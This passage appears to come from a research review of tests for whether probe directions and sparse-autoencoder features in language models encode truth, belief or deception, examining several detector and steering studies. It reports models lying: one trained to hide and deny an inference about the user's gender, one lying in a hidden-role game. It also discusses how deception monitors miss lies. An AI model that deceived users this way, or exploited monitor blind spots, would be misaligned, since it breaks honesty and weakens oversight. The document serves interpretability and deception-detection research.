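Harding presents these tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate. A researcher can't train every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed. When two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

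Yetman accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the third. Harding includes the third criterion because misrepresentation should help to explain failure, as correct representation helps to explain success. Yetman replies with two maps of Toronto. A driver who lines up an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. Accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, because the result also depends on how the driver uses the map.

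These examples are good reasons not to infer an error from bad performance alone, but weaker reasons to drop the criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets it, since we can identify the streets it gets wrong. Without some account of error, Yetman's conditions also leave the disjunction problem unsolved. They require a state to carry usable information about a feature and to help cause reliable behaviour related to that feature. A variable that responds to horses and to cows in the dark could meet them for "horse" and for "horse or cow in the dark".

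### Standards for beliefs

The question of error is especially important for truth variables because a model can have false beliefs. A high score for a false statement might mean that the probe has found the wrong variable, or that it has found the right one and the model believes the statement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a variable is enough like a belief to be called one. A variable can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

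Accuracy means that the variable correctly classifies most statements whose truth the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter must first assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can identify mistakes about harder subjects only later. Someone who claims that the variable encodes truth therefore can't attribute false beliefs to the model on every subject.

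Coherence means that a variable's scores are consistent across negations, paraphrases and combinations of statements. Researchers can check it without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model should not believe both. Coherence also helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a variable that tracks something else. Suppose a variable gives "Bats are blind" a high score. If the model believes this, "Bats can see" should get a low score. A variable that only tracks the absence of "not" would give both sentences high scores. But a variable for common belief could be as coherent as one for truth, so coherence alone doesn't show that a variable encodes truth.

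Uniformity means that the same method of reading the variable works on every subject. A direction would fail if it pointed toward true statements about cities but toward false statements about animals. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then it would have no single variable for truth.

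Use means that the model relies on the variable as it would rely on a belief. In one imagined example, a model has to choose between a $50 record player and a similar $75 one for somebody who wants to save money. A researcher pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false. If the model now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", the false value has affected its reasoning as a false belief would. This test is more informative than asking the model to mark the statement true or false, because a direction for the word "true" could change that answer too. It is also harder to carry out in general, because false beliefs affect an honest model and a deceptive one differently.

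Herrmann and Levinstein call Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because any variable that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value to a statement. That is correct once a researcher has established that the variable represents truth. In a dissociation test that is still in dispute, so the researcher has to show that a wrong score reflects a false belief and doesn't correctly track something else.

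### When error becomes an excuse

Attributing a variable's response to error is most convincing when researchers can check the proposed cause separately. Lovering and Pavlick showed people images of simple shapes from 18 invented classes and asked them to classify new ones. The most common answer was right only 63% of the time, and people regularly confused two of the classes because they could hardly see whether the edges were clean or fuzzy. If that is the cause, sharper, larger images should reduce the confusion. Likewise, if darkness explains why a cow activates a "horse" variable, the activation should fall as the picture gets brighter. If it stays high for a cow in full sunlight, anyone who still claims that the variable encodes "horse" needs another explanation for the error.

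Without such a cause, a defender can assume as many errors as the results require. Suppose the variable goes with a rival in nine out of ten independently designed conflict cases. If the label is right and the variable is wrong 10% of the time, the probability of this result is

$$10 \times 0.1^9 \times 0.9 = 9 \times 10^{-9}.$$

If the rival label is right and the variable has the same error rate, the probability is 0.39. A defender of the original label can remove the difference by claiming that the variable is wrong 90% of the time in exactly these cases. But then both labels predict the same activations, and only the network's behaviour could still provide evidence for the original label over the rival.

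The claim can still hold here if the network consistently behaves as though the concept were present, as the animal does when it flees from an imaginary predator. If the network doesn't behave that way, the defender may say that later layers corrected the error. That is also possible, but the defender should then make a further prediction, such as that the network will answer wrongly when the picture hides the cow's horns. The appeal to error becomes an excuse when the defender explains away each failed prediction and never accepts a new one. To prevent this, researchers can decide before the experiment which results would make them give up the label.

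The distinction may matter less to someone who only wants to use the variable as a monitor, because the monitor misses the same cases either way. It matters more to a developer who wants to repair the monitor. If the model itself fails to recognise the lies that a "deception" monitor misses, the developer has to improve the model. If the model recognises them and the variable tracks vocabulary, the developer should look for a different variable.

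## What can be tested when the concept has no agreed boundary?

A conflict case requires a judgment about whether the named concept is present. Everyone agrees on this for coffee or a disc on an Othello board, but competent judges often disagree about deception, reasoning and emotion. They tend to disagree about the unusual cases that would best distinguish a label from the alternatives.

Suppose a "deception" variable stays low while a model bluffs in a card game. A critic says the variable missed a case of deception. A defender replies that bluffing is part of the game, so the low value is correct. They may agree about everything the model did and disagree only about whether "deception" includes bluffing.

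When a concept has no agreed boundary, both defenders and critics of the claim that a variable encodes it can exploit the ambiguity. Suppose a variable agrees with the deception label in 80 of 100 cases. A defender who discards 15 of the 20 failures as "not really deception" raises the accuracy from 80% to 94% without changing the variable. A critic can demand that the variable respond to every form of deception and to nothing else, although people would list different forms. Knowing why judges disagree about what counts as deception helps avoid both problems.

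### Three kinds of looseness

Some concepts have a vague boundary. It is hardly deceptive for a salesperson to call a one-year-old car "practically new", and it is deceptive to say this of a ten-year-old car, but there is no exact age at which the deception starts. A judge who knows everything about a five-year-old car may still be unsure whether the description is deceptive. It is similarly unclear whether the car-tyre passage contains "reasoning".

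In other cases, one word covers several concepts. Researchers who study deception in language models use at least four definitions:

- Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are concerned with strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in somebody in order to achieve something.
- Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, study lying, which means making a false statement while believing it to be false, whatever the motive.
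- Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*, say that a model deceives if it knows a fact but doesn't express it, so evasive answers count.
- Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction. They gave a small model a secret word that had to stay hidden, asked for the word, and counted keeping the secret as deception.

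| Case | Smith and colleagues | Cooney and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer chosen to mislead | yes | no | yes | no |
| Declining to reveal a password, as instructed | no | no | yes | yes |
| A known falsehood produced by a trained reflex | no | yes | yes | no |

Any two of these definitions differ on at least one case. Each team can be certain of its own answers, and the disagreement would disappear if the four teams each used a different word.

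Finally, a concept may be defined by an agent's intentions. People can then agree on the definition and still not know whether a case meets it, because the same words or actions fit several intentions. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from animal research. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and only this counts as strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is hard to place. If it whines in the same way at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. More evidence can help here, unlike with a vague boundary, but it has to show what the agent would do in other situations.

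Such evidence is hard to get from a language model. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because we know roughly what it wants, but researchers are usually unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Changing the situation to find out may also change what the model believes, or lead it to play a part. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents after a security incident, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. After MASK prompts, telling Gemini that it could stop roleplaying almost always made it describe itself as Gemini again.

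A prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, another company's model, had a more lasting effect. The researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon the new identity, and they think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a variable that encodes deception should have been low, although a researcher who knew the model's real name might easily have labelled the statement deceptive.

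### Misleading with true statements

Many lie detectors look for statements that a model represents as false. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods would also catch all strategic deception, with some false alarms. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes this with an example from an American court case. A lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never held a personal account.

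Berger wrote or selected three answers to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. He then tested probes he had trained to separate true statements from false ones. He trained some on statements alone and others on the same statements as replies to a question. The table gives the share of answers that each probe classified as deceptive.

| Model | Training texts | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
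|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

The statement-trained probes flagged misleading truths at least twice as often as honest answers, but much less often than lies. A probe for falsehood should flag misleading truths about as often as honest answers, and a probe for deception should flag them about as often as lies, so neither "false" nor "deceptive" describes these probes well.

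The dialogue-trained probes caught more of the misleading answers, and Berger suggests that they may have picked up something about deceptiveness. A simpler explanation is that they learned to detect replies that don't answer the question. When the question is what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading reply is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which isn't a correct answer whether or not it misleads anybody. Testing the probes on an irrelevant but harmless reply, such as "Hippos live in Africa," would distinguish the two explanations.

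Some of the answers are also close to the vague boundary. One "misleading" option says that a manta ray appears to fly through its surroundings with flapping wings, which many people would accept as a fair description of how it swims. A perfect deception detector might therefore score below 100% in the middle column. The models were also reading answers that Berger had supplied when the probes produced these figures, so no model was trying to deceive anyone. The experiment is good evidence that a truth probe will miss many misleading statements. Those misses count against the label "deception" only under some definitions, and if the label were "lie", the probe would be right not to flag these statements.

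### Splitting deception into kinds

If "deception" covers several concepts, researchers can test them separately. One natural division is between deception that a prompt asks for and deception that a model produces unasked. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a fact and a scenario. Some prompts told the model to deceive, either by inventing something (fabrication) or by leaving something out (omission), while others only gave it a reason to deceive.

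The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception overlapped only partly, with a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest replies) of 0.980 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous deception. When a probe trained on instructed replies was also used to classify the type of deception, it correctly identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications.

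Steering, however, had a larger effect with the instructed directions. On prompts that only gave the model a reason to deceive, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9.

The two settings differ in how the replies were labelled, as well as in whether the model was told to deceive. Luikham labelled the instructed replies by their instructions, but used a language model to judge the spontaneous ones by their content. A probe trained on instructed replies could therefore succeed by detecting traces of the instruction, which wouldn't help it on spontaneous replies. Other deception probes are known to respond to instructions to deceive.

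Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to lie, so the prompt didn't have to ask them to. They also checked that the models believed the opposite of their statements, because a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. In seven existing families of models trained to behave deceptively or hide something, they found little evidence of beliefs that contradicted the models' statements.

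They made 13 models. One treats the user as a woman but hides this. When a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms in the translation. When the user asks directly about their gender, the model reasons that it should deny knowing, then does so. The translation and the reasoning together are much better evidence of a lie than a false statement alone would be.

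The researchers tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracies were between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but between 0.50 (guessing) and 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, but that comparison favoured it, because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

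This is a stronger test than most because the definition of lying was fixed and the beliefs were checked. The detectors may have been tracking the instruction to lie, or the training may have changed how the models represent lying. In either case, high scores on prompted lies did not reliably predict performance on other lies. However, verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out, so the method cannot test a model that conceals its belief everywhere.

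Natarajan and colleagues split deception more finely, training probes for 16 types from a published taxonomy, such as bluffs, forgeries and white lies. If each type had its own variable, the probe trained on that type should be among the best at detecting it. On artificial examples, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only half the types, though random ranking would achieve this for only about three of the 16. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.85. The counterfeit probe did not belong to any group, although forging and counterfeiting mean almost the same thing in English. Dividing a loose concept into the types that ordinary language distinguishes therefore doesn't guarantee that the parts match anything in the network.

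One of their examples is easier to judge because no ordinary definition would call the model's answer deceptive. A prompt told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a general-purpose deception probe flagged the reply. The researchers suspect that this probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The false alarm is therefore evidence against labeling the probe "deception" under any ordinary definition of the word.

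### Is there a single variable to find?

Testing whether a variable encodes "deception" makes most sense if some variable could encode it. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) argue that there may be no such variable. Calling a system deceptive gives what they call an intentional description, which explains behaviour by beliefs and aims. Directions and circuits belong to an algorithmic description of how the system works. In what they call a simple correspondence, one variable matches the intentional state, as a refusal direction roughly matches a model's "decision" to refuse. They see too little evidence to assume that this holds in general.

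Deception might instead be made up of simpler states, or the network might implement it in several ways, depending on how a question is phrased. Deception might also be a pattern in the whole system's behaviour that doesn't correspond to any one part. Angelou and Smith illustrate this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, so the visitor won't find it in another building.

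Suppose a chess program searches many moves ahead and chooses move A over move B. We can reasonably say that the program knows A is better. Some variable must record the final choice, but there may be no variable that records the reasons, because they are spread across the whole search. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) calls this a tacit representation and suggests that goals and deceptiveness might be tacit too.

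More broadly, he argues against the idea that a complete list of directions, each with a simple meaning, would explain a network. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions (the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis), but doubts that they represent all or nearly all features that way (the strong form). He also doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds.

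The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. An autoencoder could describe them with six features, or with nine if its dictionary has room for one per combination. With nine, a "red circle" feature would fail as a feature for "red", although the network does represent red. So whether a feature looks too narrow for its label may depend on the dictionary's size.

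Lewis Smith argues that a variable's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small models, he found features that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although their top-activating examples suggested something more specific. A variable could also have a function that has no name outside the computation, like the counter in a program that repeats a step.

A small example shows how deception could lack a variable of its own even in a simple network. Berger proposes looking for what a model represents its listener as believing. Let $b$ be 1 if the model takes a claim to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false. Let $u$ be 1 if the model expects the listener to believe the claim after the reply, and −1 if it expects the listener to believe the opposite. The model expects to leave the listener with a false belief exactly when

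$$b \times u = -1.$$

For the claim "Bronston had a personal Swiss account", Bronston's values would be $b = 1$ and $u = -1$, although everything he said in that answer was true. A linear probe can't compute the product $bu$ from $b$ and $u$, for the same reason that it can't compute a disc's colour from "mine" and whose turn it is. Both variables could pass every dissociation test even if the network had no direction for deception.

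Even the product would leave out intention. A teacher who simplifies a topic may expect a pupil to form a slightly false belief without aiming at it. A researcher could test for intention by changing $u$ and checking whether the model changes its reply. If the reply is aimed at making the listener wrong, the model should try something else when it expects the first attempt to fail, as a poker player would, unlike an opossum playing dead.

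Angelou and Smith recommend studying such components, including a model's representations of itself and of the user. They admit that the plan may fail if important components are tacit. So even if dissociation tests rejected every candidate variable, that would not show that a model can't deceive.

### Berg and colleagues' deception features

An unsettled label matters most when a further conclusion depends on it. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to focus continuously on their own focusing, and most of the models then described some kind of experience. The researchers wanted to know whether the models were just role-playing.

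They took six SAE features from Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the focusing exercise, they asked the model, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" In each trial they steered two to four of the features together. The model said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them.

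Amplifying the deception and roleplay features made the models claim experience less often, whereas it should have produced more of these claims if they were an act. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that, taken at face value, the models may be roleplaying their *denials* of experience. They do not claim that the models are conscious, but even their more modest conclusion depends on whether the features actually encode deception and roleplay.

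| What the features might encode | Why suppressing them could produce "yes" | What the answer reveals about the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what the model takes to be false | It stops giving a denial it doesn't believe | It represents itself as conscious, rightly or wrongly |
| An AI assistant's trained way of describing itself | It drops its standard disclaimer | Little or nothing |
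| The subject of pretence and trickery | It no longer treats its earlier statements as an act | Little or nothing |

The researchers offer three pieces of evidence that the features are about honesty. The model scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Steering had little systematic effect on responses to requests for violent or otherwise disallowed content, so the features don't simply control obedience to safety training. Without the focusing exercise, steering produced no claims of experience, so it probably doesn't push the model towards "yes" in general.

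The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks, because a model may believe a misconception that it repeats, so a wrong answer needn't be dishonest. The comparison also doesn't show whether suppression improved the answers or amplification damaged them. The test with disallowed content doesn't rule out the possibility in the second row of the table, because a trained disclaimer about consciousness differs from a refusal to write something violent.

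One of the six labels, "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", fits the result poorly. Amplifying such a feature should make the model hide that it is a machine, and so make it more likely to claim experience, yet amplification produced denials of experience. Berg and colleagues treat this kind of result as evidence about the model's sincerity, but it could equally be evidence that the label is wrong.

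In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features control lying. They put models in a game of hidden roles, at a point where telling the truth would probably mean losing. Llama 3.3 70B was secretly the "Slugmaster" but told the other players that it was a Snail. It kept lying whether the researchers turned a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up, and adjusting other deception features didn't stop the lie either. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when the researchers applied it to a banana feature.

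These trials were few and preliminary, and DeLeeuw and colleagues did not repeat Berg's joint steering of several features. Several of Berg's features are supposed to encode roleplay, so they can't all be defended by saying that a lie told as part of a game is only roleplay. That defense also raises the question of why features that don't control a plain lie in a game should reveal whether a model is sincere about its experience.

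A better test would use questions with undisputed answers, so that researchers could interpret the result without defining consciousness or deception. After the same exercise and steering, they could ask whether the model has a body or remembers its childhood. If suppressing the features makes the model more honest, it should still say no. If it says yes, the features don't control honesty, and its claims of consciousness need another explanation.

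Even a correct label would not establish whether a model has experience. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. Its answers would then not be deceptive, but they still wouldn't be evidence of experience.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against a shifting boundary is to write down the definition and classify the borderline cases before measuring anything. Cooney and colleagues did part of this by choosing a definition of lying and building their models to meet it. This makes the results less general, because another team can choose a different definition just as carefully, and its results will then concern a different concept. Researchers can recover some generality by scoring the same variable under several definitions. If the variable fails under all of them, as the general-purpose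 probe did on the Boeing answer, the conclusion doesn't depend on which definition is right.

Researchers can also restrict the test to cases that clearly are or aren't deception. This works well for checking whether a variable encodes deception or just the vocabulary associated with it. A variable that encodes deception should respond to a lie that uses none of that vocabulary, and should not respond to an honest summary of a film about con artists. The restriction works less well for distinguishing deception from closely related concepts such as roleplay, secrecy and error, because the cases needed to do so are often disputed. A variable that passes the test may therefore still encode one of those concepts instead.

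Researchers can keep the difficult cases by splitting the concept into parts, but they then give up the single name. Each part needs its own label, rivals and conflict cases. The forgery and counterfeit probes suggest that the network's internal variables may not follow a reasonable division of the word's meaning. Researchers also have to choose the division before testing, because otherwise splitting becomes another way to discard failures.

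Measuring agreement between judges shows how far to trust the verdicts. Luikham labelled 120 replies by hand and compared them with the language model's labels. They agreed on 85% of replies for fabrication and 82% for omission. Suppose two judges are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each is right with probability $q$, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.82 when $q$ is 0.9. Even a perfect omission detector would then match either judge's labels only 90% of the time.

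The same 82% could also come from a mixture of easy cases and cases where the judges can only guess. If the judges always agree on 64% of the replies and guess on the other 36%, they agree on $0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.82$ of all replies. If most of the conflict cases fall in that 36%, their labels are nearly worthless despite the high overall agreement. Researchers should therefore report agreement on the conflict cases separately. Even high agreement there doesn't prove the verdicts are right, because judges can share a mistake. Luikham's language-model judge sometimes marked a reply as an omission just because it left out details the user didn't need, and a second model of the same kind might well do the same.

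People can often agree on comparisons without agreeing on where a concept's boundary lies. For example, they may disagree about where fear begins but still agree that an 8,000 mg dose of Tylenol is more frightening than a 1,000 mg dose. Likewise, when an edit changes only the rival, judges have to agree that the concept stayed the same, but they don't have to agree that it was present. Such tests can show whether a variable moves in the right direction, or moves when it shouldn't. They can't locate the boundary, so they don't give a developer a threshold for raising an alarm.

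The remaining option is to drop the disputed name and describe what the variable does. Lim and colleagues found that two features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", strongly influenced whether their model kept a word secret. Those names fit the experiment better than "deception" does, since an assistant can keep a password secret without deceiving anyone. But they are still labels and need their own tests. When the researchers amplified their ten most common features, the model revealed the word on half of the prompts where it had previously kept it secret, which the description "keeps secrets" doesn't predict. Anyone can check such results by looking for the word in the reply, but they don't tell a developer whether the model was lying.
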